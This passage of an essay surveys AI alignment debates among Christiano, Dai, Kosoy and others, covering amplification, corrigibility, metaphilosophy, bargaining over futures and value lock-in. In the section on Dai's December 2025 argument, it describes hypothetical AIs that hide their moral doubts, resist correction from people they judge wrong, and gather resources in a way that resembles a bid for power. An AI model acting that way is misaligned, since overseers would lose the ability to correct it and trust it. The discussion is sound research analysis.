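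In IDA, a person who receives a question too hard to answer alone splits it into easier ones, gives those to copies of the current AI, and combines the answers. This team should do better than the person or the copies would alone. Designers then train a new AI to imitate the whole team and produce its answers directly. In the next round, the person works with copies of the new AI, so the team can take on harder questions. Designers hope that many rounds will produce a very capable AI without any single step that goes beyond what a human with good assistants could do.

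The first human job is to train the AI to reason corrigibly. Designers need people for this because nobody can yet define corrigible reasoning exactly. Christiano thought enough progress in the mathematical theory of agents could make this job unnecessary. The second job belongs to the users. The finished AI helps them get what they "really" want, and no theory could replace them because the information about what they want is in them.

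Shah said he had been talking only about the first job. For the trainers, Christiano saw two kinds of remedy. One is to prepare them better, which could make their mistakes rarer or make them as competent as the method requires. The other is to use people in ways that still work when they make mistakes, because he thought it was clear that most human safety problems cannot be removed.

An example of the second remedy is a low-bandwidth overseer, a person who sees only a very small amount of information at a time. A message of a few words leaves little room for a manipulative argument. According to *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, designers must first find ways to break every task into tiny pieces without losing either ability or corrigibility. Suppose the task is to decide what action the user wants. Asking first what the user's values are, and then which action is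 best according to those values, is not corrigible, even though the split seems natural. If the first answer is slightly wrong, the second step looks for the action that best serves the wrong values, without considering the user's wish to be consulted. The overseer also can't exercise much moral judgment on a few words without context.

These remedies don't help with users, because a company can select and train its raters but can't choose wiser customers. Christiano's suggestions for users were broader: technologies, insights or policies that would make people more likely to deliberate well, or would reduce the outside pressures that corrupt values. He supported such work but regarded it as separate from intent alignment.

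Dai asked whom the AI would obey under this arrangement. Christiano usually pictured the overseer and user as something like a Google engineer and a visitor to Google's website. The engineer trains the system to answer questions such as what the agent should do to be corrigible to a customer, Alice. Christiano accepted that the engineers' imperfect motives would probably make the AI imperfectly corrigible. Dai pointed out that Alice wouldn't be able to modify the AI or shut it down, and that it would refuse to tell her how to hack into a bank. He suggested that "helpful to the extent allowed by Google policies" described it better. Alice therefore depends on the company's judgment as well as her own, and either can be wrong.

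Dai also asked whether Christiano's main argument for corrigibility still held with two people involved. Christiano had argued that an AI with only a rough idea of its overseer's preferences would still know that the overseer wants that idea to become more accurate, so small errors should shrink over time. Christiano replied that the AI learns during training to answer questions about how to serve Alice, so nobody swaps in a new person afterwards. This is a reasonable answer about the AI's errors, but if Alice's own values are corrupted, a more accurate picture of them does not help.

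### Whether an AI should accept correction from unsafe people

Dai claims that corrigibility is in some ways opposed to safety. A commenter replied that an AI can be corrigible by anyone, so the problem is only that humans in the real world may be the wrong choice. Designers could instead make the AI corrigible by idealized humans, or by people in a safe environment.

Dai thought that idealized humans would not be perfectly safe either, and that an AI that understood philosophical reasoning for itself might be safer than one that deferred to them. He also thought that corrigibility would make AIs less transparent to one another and so less able to cooperate. Presumably this is because an AI that will follow whatever instruction its operator gives next can't make very credible promises.

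Another commenter described corrigibility as a stage. An AI that doesn't yet know what its goal should be takes direction from its operators, then acts more and more on the goal as it learns it. Corrigible AIs may be easier to build, and people could use them to build aligned ones. Treating corrigibility as a stage would also reduce its conflict with the hybrid approach, since the AI could accept correction while it still understood the idealized humans poorly. But someone has to decide when the stage is over, and the humans may already be corrupted by then, while an AI that decides for itself is no longer corrigible.

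Which risk is greater depends on whether the AI or its overseers are more likely to be wrong. Designers can't yet reliably give an AI the goal they intend, so for now an AI that resists correction seems more dangerous than one that accepts some bad corrections. Dai's argument becomes stronger as AIs become better than their overseers at the questions the overseers correct them on.

### An AI that can do philosophy

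Dai thought the solution that would rely least on humans being safe was to solve metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it correct. Researchers would work out what "doing philosophy" consists of and teach an AI to do it. The AI, rather than the researchers, could then find out what is good, or work out people's true values from their confused ones. Dai called this a "white-box" approach, meaning that people would understand the method and wouldn't have to trust a system merely because its answers looked wise. He thought it might be the only way to solve human safety problems fully.

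Shah was pessimistic because people have spent thousands of years trying to work out what is good to do, without much consensus. He doubted that designers could build an AI that would surpass all that effort and be completely correct, especially on the first attempt and without human feedback. Dai answered that thousands of years of human thought are a tiny fraction of the computation the universe could carry out, and that most of the effort had gone into asking what is good, with little spent on what philosophy is. He added that an AI could improve on human performance without being completely correct. Dai was also pessimistic, but because he thought someone would probably build an unsafe AI before researchers could develop these ideas.

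Lack of past effort is a reason to try, but it is weak evidence about how long success would take. Dai has since compared metaphilosophy with metaethics (the study of what moral claims are and whether any are true) and the philosophy of mathematics, and concluded that success may take at least several decades. He regards this as one reason for a long pause in AI development. A commenter in that later discussion was more optimistic and argued that theoretical computer science finally makes such problems tractable. Another replied that the formal versions would leave out everything that makes people care about the problems.

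In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful than Dai and thinks it reasonably likely, though not guaranteed, that AIs will be able to do good philosophy. The biggest difficulty in the essay is that nobody can generally verify the answers to philosophical questions, so a model trained on human ratings might learn only to seem profound.

Dai has compared AI companies with almost no professional philosophers on staff to a company trying to build a fusion reactor with engineers but no physicists. He doesn't expect philosophers to solve the problems directly in time. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, he urged them instead to make the problems more legible to AI researchers and decision-makers. In June 2026, he and Fin Moorhouse discussed in Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy* whether AI's wisdom must lag dangerously behind its abilities in coding,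 mathematics and science.

By December 2025, Dai had found a reason to doubt that an AI could be both aligned with humans and philosophically competent. *A Conflict Between AI Alignment and Philosophical Competence*, published that month, starts from the fact that metaethics is unsolved. A competent thinker should therefore be uncertain about the nature of values, and some of the plausible views are reasons against aligning with humans. If morality is objective, perhaps an AI should follow it even when it conflicts with what humans want. If an agent's real values are the ones it would arrive at after ideal reflection, the AI's may differ from those of any human. A philosophically competent AI therefore couldn't be certain that it ought to serve people.

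Dai concluded that training an AI to be more aligned may damage its philosophical reasoning, because such reasoning produces doubts that the training discourages. The AI might settle on the view that there are no moral truths, since this fits most easily with serving humans. It might instead profess uncertainty about ethics in general but never apply it to its own values, or keep its doubts and learn to hide them. Corrigibility has the same problem, because a highly competent AI would often have to accept "correction" from people who were wrong about very important matters.

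Dai said he was still quite unsure how much weight to give the argument, which had weakened his main hope for a good future apart from a long pause. The argument is strongest against requiring an AI to be completely certain that it should serve humans, and designers may not need that certainty. A person can doubt whether a promise was wise and still have good reason to keep it, and an AI unsure about ethics might likewise decide that deferring to people is best for now. Dai instead expected a competent AI to avoid moral catastrophes but gather generally useful resources until it had solved moral philosophy. That is more worrying, because its overseers might find this behavior hard to distinguish from a bid for power.

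A commenter suggested dividing the work among several systems. One would do philosophical research without seeing itself as an agent to whom the conclusions apply. Others would use that research to plan on behalf of people and institutions, and simple tools would follow instructions without attempting philosophy. The commenter wasn't sure that this would remove the conflict, but it would at least let designers train the research system to reason well without also training it to be loyal. People would still have to decide which of its conclusions to act on, and the system would be much better at making philosophical arguments than they are at checking them.

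## Whether people would reason their way to good values

In *Morality is Scary*, Dai suggested that most people don't want advice that might change their minds, which would make an AI with sound moral judgment less helpful. He worried that many alignment researchers picture people as knowing or suspecting that they are confused about morality, and as eager to reason their way to something better. He quoted a writer who imagines a "ghost" self with unlimited time and patience that can go anywhere in space and time. The writer would be inclined to listen if the ghost said "don't". Dai thought this attitude was common among moral philosophers and alignment researchers, and rare elsewhere.

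### Morality as a game for status

For everyone else, Dai turned to Will Storr's book *The Status Game*. Storr argues that people display virtue to gain standing in their group. The desire for status leads them to put other people's interests before their own, which is useful, and is why billionaires fund libraries. But people inherit only a few vague instructions to look virtuous and favour their own group. Each culture makes up the rest, and its members take the result for fact. For example, the Malagasy people of Madagascar have a taboo against eating a blind hen. Marie Stopes, the birth control campaigner whom Guardian readers voted Woman of the Millennium, was also a eugenicist who wanted to stop "unfit" people from having children.

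Storr cites a study of 11,672 organ donations in the United States, only 31 of them anonymous. This is weak evidence of status-seeking, because someone who gives a kidney to a relative can hardly do it anonymously. The variety of moral codes shows that upbringing shapes moral belief, but it doesn't show that status is the motive. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum complained to Dai that LessWrong writers use "status" as a magic word that can explain anything. Dai's fear depends only on a weaker claim, that most people don't want to put their moral beliefs at risk.

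One commenter expected that people with a superintelligent adviser would keep changing their minds and might gradually abandon poor values. Dai asked what would happen if they told the AI to make them more moral, and partly meant that they wanted fewer doubts about their current beliefs. The commenter, who believed that morality is real and that an AI could explain it, had no reason to rule this out. Storr quotes the writer Arthur Koestler on joining the Communist Party in 1931, when there was suddenly an answer to every question and doubt belonged to a tortured past. An AI that gave a user this feeling on request would be faithfully doing what the user asked, but the user would lose the doubts that might have exposed a mistake.

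Part of Dai was therefore more scared of many futures in which "alignment is solved" than of one in which an AI wipes out all life to make paperclips. He later explained that he meant his selfish part and the part most concerned with preventing suffering.

One reviewer thought the post raised a very important question but stopped too soon, and recommended leaving it out of a selection of the forum's work. The reviewer wanted a concrete scenario in which the future goes badly because people succeeded in making AI "moral", or a simple model of how moral debate in a society could lead to that outcome.

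The philosopher William MacAskill has since supplied part of such a scenario in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He expects that people will probably be able to edit their own beliefs and preferences precisely. A religious zealot could choose to stay certain whatever the evidence, and a party member could prove their loyalty by making it permanent. Ordinary people might also make their abhorrence of forbidden views permanent, under pressure from their communities. If status goes to whoever shows the most commitment, making a belief permanent would be one of the most convincing ways to show it. But this scenario is speculative, with no estimate of how many people would do this or whether some groups would admire those who refused.

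### Whether people's real values are better than their displays

Kosoy objected to dividing people into reasoners and status-seekers, arguing that nearly everyone's morality is something like a status game and that moral philosophers simply belong to a tribe that awards status differently. Dai agreed. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he describes LessWrong as a place where people gain status by pointing out that others haven't been careful or sceptical enough, and gives his own complaints about overconfident philosophers as an example.

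So the important difference between groups is what they reward. A group that rewards finding errors may reason well even if its members mainly want to impress one another. Dai worried that AI could disrupt this too, once everyone used AI advisers to compete for status through moral philosophy.

Kosoy also thinks that people's real values are largely genetic and fixed, and that the status game determines only which values they pretend to have. She defines real values as the ones that make a person look most like a rational agent. She thinks most people's real values include some concern for the happiness of others, though far more for some people than for others. If she is right, an AI could identify people's real values and serve those instead of the ones they pretend to have.

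Dai had not come across this theory before and asked Kosoy for her reasons. She hadn't written them up, but pointed to existing work on signalling and self-deception. He also observed that people whose concern for others is weak compared with their other motives have committed atrocities in the name of morality, and Kosoy agreed. An AI that served people's innate values might therefore treat third parties badly unless something else protected them.

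### Bargaining for private utopias

Kosoy's protection was a bargain among all users. She thought a reasonable bargain would at least guarantee each person a private utopia, built by the AI and as isolated from the others as that person wanted. Dai doubted that isolation would suit people who spend much of their lives competing for status. Kosoy answered that the AI could create inhabitants for each utopia, and that people who agreed on a common one could share it. Nobody could simulate another existing person without consent. Someone could still create low-status people to lord it over. Kosoy conceded that this could be bad, but she far preferred even this to extinction.

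The AI would bargain by comparing possible futures with a fallback, the outcome if there is no agreement. Kosoy chose everyone's death as the fallback because she assumed this would happen if nobody built an aligned AI. With this fallback, no user would have to accept a future they considered worse than death.

Many futures would pass that test, and Dai asked what would protect a person whom a large group wanted to punish. The answer depends on the rule for choosing among those futures. The Nash rule multiplies everyone's gains over the fallback and picks the future with the largest product. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives everyone the same share of the most they could each gain, and makes that share as large as possible.

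In an invented example, 1,000 people hate one man, and each of the 1,001 could gain at most 1. If the AI leaves him alone, everyone gains 0.90. If it lets the others torment him, each of them gains 0.91 and he gains 0.01, so his life is barely better than death. The Nash product is about 700 times larger when they torment him, because the 1,000 small gains, multiplied together, outweigh his loss. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the AI leaves him alone, because tormenting him would cut his share of his maximum gain from 90% to 1% and raise everyone else's only slightly. Kosoy thought this rule looked better, although it could go wrong if some users' maximum gains were enormously larger than others'.

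A user who wants everyone dead is harder to deal with. No possible agreement would improve on the fallback for that person, so the bargaining would fail for everybody. Kosoy suggested filtering out such outliers. A commenter thought some almost certainly exist, and saw no principled rule for deciding whom to exclude.

Kosoy then proposed two rounds of bargaining. In the first, the AI treats each user as if everyone else's experiences were already ideal from that user's point of view, so a wish to see the hated man suffer has no effect. The result becomes the fallback for the second round, which uses everyone's full preferences but can't leave the man worse off than the first result did. The commenter also found a gap in this proposal: someone might want an experience of their own that contained an exact copy of the man suffering, and wishes about one's own experiences still count in the first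 round. Kosoy was cautiously optimistic that a more developed theory could close the gap.

All of this assumes that the AI knows what people want, but users would have reason to mislead it. Kosoy proposed giving each user an "AI lawyer" to represent them as well as possible. Dai pointed out that the lawyers would have the same reason to lie as their clients. A lawyer could declare a tolerable future worse than death, which would rule it out as a possible agreement and perhaps force one that was better for the client. If too many lawyers did this, no possible agreement would be left. Each lawyer would accept a slightly higher risk of failure to benefit its client, as countries do in an arms race, so the chance of everyone dying could not be zero.

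Kosoy agreed that the lawyers were not a very satisfactory solution. Her alternatives included reading people's preferences from uploaded minds, building perfect lie detectors (which might miss self-deception), and learning from behaviour from before anyone had a reason to mislead the AI.

### How much a private utopia would waste

Dai also objected that a bargain could satisfy every user and still waste almost everything. He guessed that Kosoy's guaranteed minimum lies about midway between extinction and the best possible future on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies the value by the same amount. Suppose, purely for illustration, that extinction is worth 1 and the best future is worth 10⁴⁰. The midpoint is then 10²⁰, which is a hundred quintillion times better than extinction. As a share of the best future, it is

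10²⁰ ÷ 10⁴⁰ = 10⁻²⁰,

or one part in a hundred quintillion. A utilitarian, who adds up well-being and considers twice as much of it twice as good, would be nearly as disappointed as if everyone had died.

Kosoy replied that she wasn't a utilitarian and that hardly anyone was. She said a utilitarian superintelligence would probably kill her and everyone she loves, because it could use their atoms for happier minds. Dai said he wasn't a utilitarian either, since he didn't know what his values were or should be. But he thought there was a significant chance that something like utilitarianism was right, and he wanted a future that wouldn't be a huge disappointment whatever he eventually concluded. Kosoy answered that if most people turned out to be utilitarians, the bargain would give them a universe that suited them. Dai asked what would happen if she turned out to be a utilitarian and most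 people didn't.

In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* (2026), Fin Moorhouse, a researcher at Forethought, argued against despairing over such tiny fractions. A future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one may sound barren, but it could be vastly better than today's world, and all the joy in it would be real. Dai's calculation is compatible with this. The calculation gives people reason to care a great deal about which good future they get, and Dai conceded that a utilitarian would prefer almost any "aligned" future to paperclips.

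### Letting AIs compete while people think

In 2021 Christiano proposed a way to give people time to work out what they want before anyone settles the future. He distinguished deliberation from competition, which includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars. Competition pushes people toward whatever helps them win, such as the ideologies that spread best and whichever AI is available first. Pausing competition would be very hard, because people would have to stop any economic development that could later give someone an advantage.

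Christiano wanted to separate deliberation from competition. Suppose Alice and Bob are rivals, and each has an aligned AI that earns money, fights if necessary and keeps its owner safe. Alice and Bob can then live recognizably human lives and take perhaps ten years, or even a generation, to get a clearer idea of what they want. They then tell their AIs how to use the influence the AIs have gathered.

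The plan requires aligned AI, since an unaligned AI would end up competing with its owner. Even with aligned AI, persuasion limits how far anyone can separate deliberation from competition. Alice and Bob need other people's experience and arguments, and need company to stay sane. But any conversation also gives each of them a chance to mislead the other, and a motive to become smarter quickly to get better at manipulation. They could deliberate apart for a long time, but then they wouldn't learn from each other, and one might return hostile. They could also agree on rules against manipulation, though Dai noted that almost nobody was studying how to define or enforce such rules. Christiano expected the whole process to be messy.

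The competition might also end before Alice and Bob reach an agreement. Once Alice's AI has clearly won, she has less reason to offer Bob the respect that each would have promised the other when neither knew the outcome. Christiano suggested making a quick promise early on to divide resources later, according to a prediction of what they would have agreed to without knowing who would win, though he called such ideas "pretty weird".

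Dai asked what would motivate people to think once AIs did the competing. People now think and talk largely to signal intelligence, loyalty or wealth, which brings them allies, mates and better careers. Without those rewards, they might deliberate more honestly, or they might not bother to deliberate.

### What bad deliberation could cost

Dai estimated that people will lose "easily >50%" of the future's potential value by failing to deliberate correctly. Christiano guessed that they would lose about 10% to "easy" failures, which the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% to "hard" ones. Neither offered a calculation, but their reasons explain much of the difference between their estimates.

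Dai suspected that people reason as well as they do only because of competition. Current standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment, and they spread largely through conquest, or because other societies wanted to avoid conquest or match their rivals' living standards. Without such pressure, he expected the standards to drift. People hold beliefs partly as signals, so ideas about what counts as a good argument can change like fashions. Technologies such as cable news and social media disturb these ideas further. In the past, groups that happened to adopt effective standards gained influence over the rest. It is unclear what would correct the drift if AIs kept everyone safe and rich.

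He saw signs of decline around him. In local policy debates, people weighed arguments by the speaker's race and sex. Someone he had trusted with a lot of his money feared for his life because he was going to get the COVID vaccine.

Christiano shared part of this worry. He called competition an important check on people's sanity, since a community that reasons badly normally loses influence to people with more accurate views. Under his plan, it would keep its resources however badly it reasoned. He thought competition might halve the easy failures but would do little about most of the hard ones. He also saw little evidence that societies get permanently worse at reasoning, and Dai acknowledged that he had no direct evidence of this. A few bad years in one country are weak evidence about the next thousand years. But Christiano's figures imply that nearly everyone will eventually give up their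 bad ideas, and Dai asked what would make them do so.

In the past, death was one remedy for people never changing their minds, because new generations replaced them. Lock-in could remove this remedy by making a set of values or beliefs permanent. Christiano considered lock-in the main source of his first 10%. *AGI and Lock-In*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence would make it feasible to preserve detailed values far into the future.

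Drawing on that work, MacAskill describes how a government that dominated the world could do this. It would align an AI with a constitution, give it the power to enforce the rules, and store copies in several places. As the AIs in charge learned and changed, the government could reload the original to check that their goals had not changed. Immortal leaders, or citizens designed to approve of them, would remove other common causes of change.

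If people usually recover from bad ideas within a century or two, losses stay small unless someone makes a bad idea permanent first. Christiano favoured restricting some of the binding commitments that AI might make possible, though he called this "paternalistic". He thought totalitarian states were only a small part of the danger, and that a global democracy might be no better at avoiding lock-in. He considered bad deliberation comparable in importance to AI alignment, and guessed that it received between a tenth and a hundredth as much investment.

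### Whether careful reflection would lead to agreement

Having time to think is of little use if thinking doesn't lead to good values. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people would agree on the right values and act on them, even with superintelligent advisers and no early lock-in. People now agree on the value of health and wealth partly because these serve almost any goal. With far more power, someone who wanted the most intense pleasure and someone who wanted to satisfy people's preferences would build very different worlds. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and their views may move much further apart as they do more, just as two walkers who leave the same spot in different directions get further apart as they go.

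Past moral progress is weak evidence of future agreement, because people measure it by the values that history happened to give them. Some of that progress came from outside pressure. In 1890, after the US government pressed the Mormon Church to end polygamy, the church's president announced a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. This fits Storr's picture of morality, but it fits Kosoy's theory less well, because a display that began under pressure seems to have become sincere belief.

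Greater wealth may not make people much more altruistic either. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires give away about 6% of what their fortunes would earn at a 5% return.

The two also argue that agreement is unlikely whether or not objective moral truths exist. If they exist, they may seem so alien that people wouldn't care about them after learning them, or would prefer not to learn them. If they don't, people who start from different intuitions have little reason to reach the same conclusions.

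Moorhouse and MacAskill place more hope in trade. If most people want a fairly ordinary utopia and a minority wants as much well-being as possible, the majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy. Both would get nearly everything they want. This deal would answer much of Dai's objection about waste, and it fits Kosoy's belief that most people care little about what happens far away. Trade also requires much less agreement, because the right view needs only some supporters with bargaining power.

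Trade works badly when several groups want all the galaxies for different purposes. It also gives people a reason to make threats, such as promising to mistreat animals unless people who care about them hand over resources. If even a small share of resources went into carrying out such threats, the harm could cancel much of the good.

These arguments raised MacAskill's estimate of the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, from less than 1% of what it could be to between 5% and 10%. His estimate covers every way a surviving civilization might fall short, so it isn't directly comparable with Christiano's total of 20% lost to bad deliberation, but it is much gloomier. Dai calls himself "similarly pessimistic" and is reluctant to give a number. He thinks the vast majority of people lack both the mental capacity and the philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values, and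 that a breakthrough in metaphilosophy is needed that is so convincing everyone accepts it. Trade could work without such a breakthrough, but people would have to know what they wanted before they signed an agreement, and an agreement that AIs enforced forever would itself be a form of lock-in.
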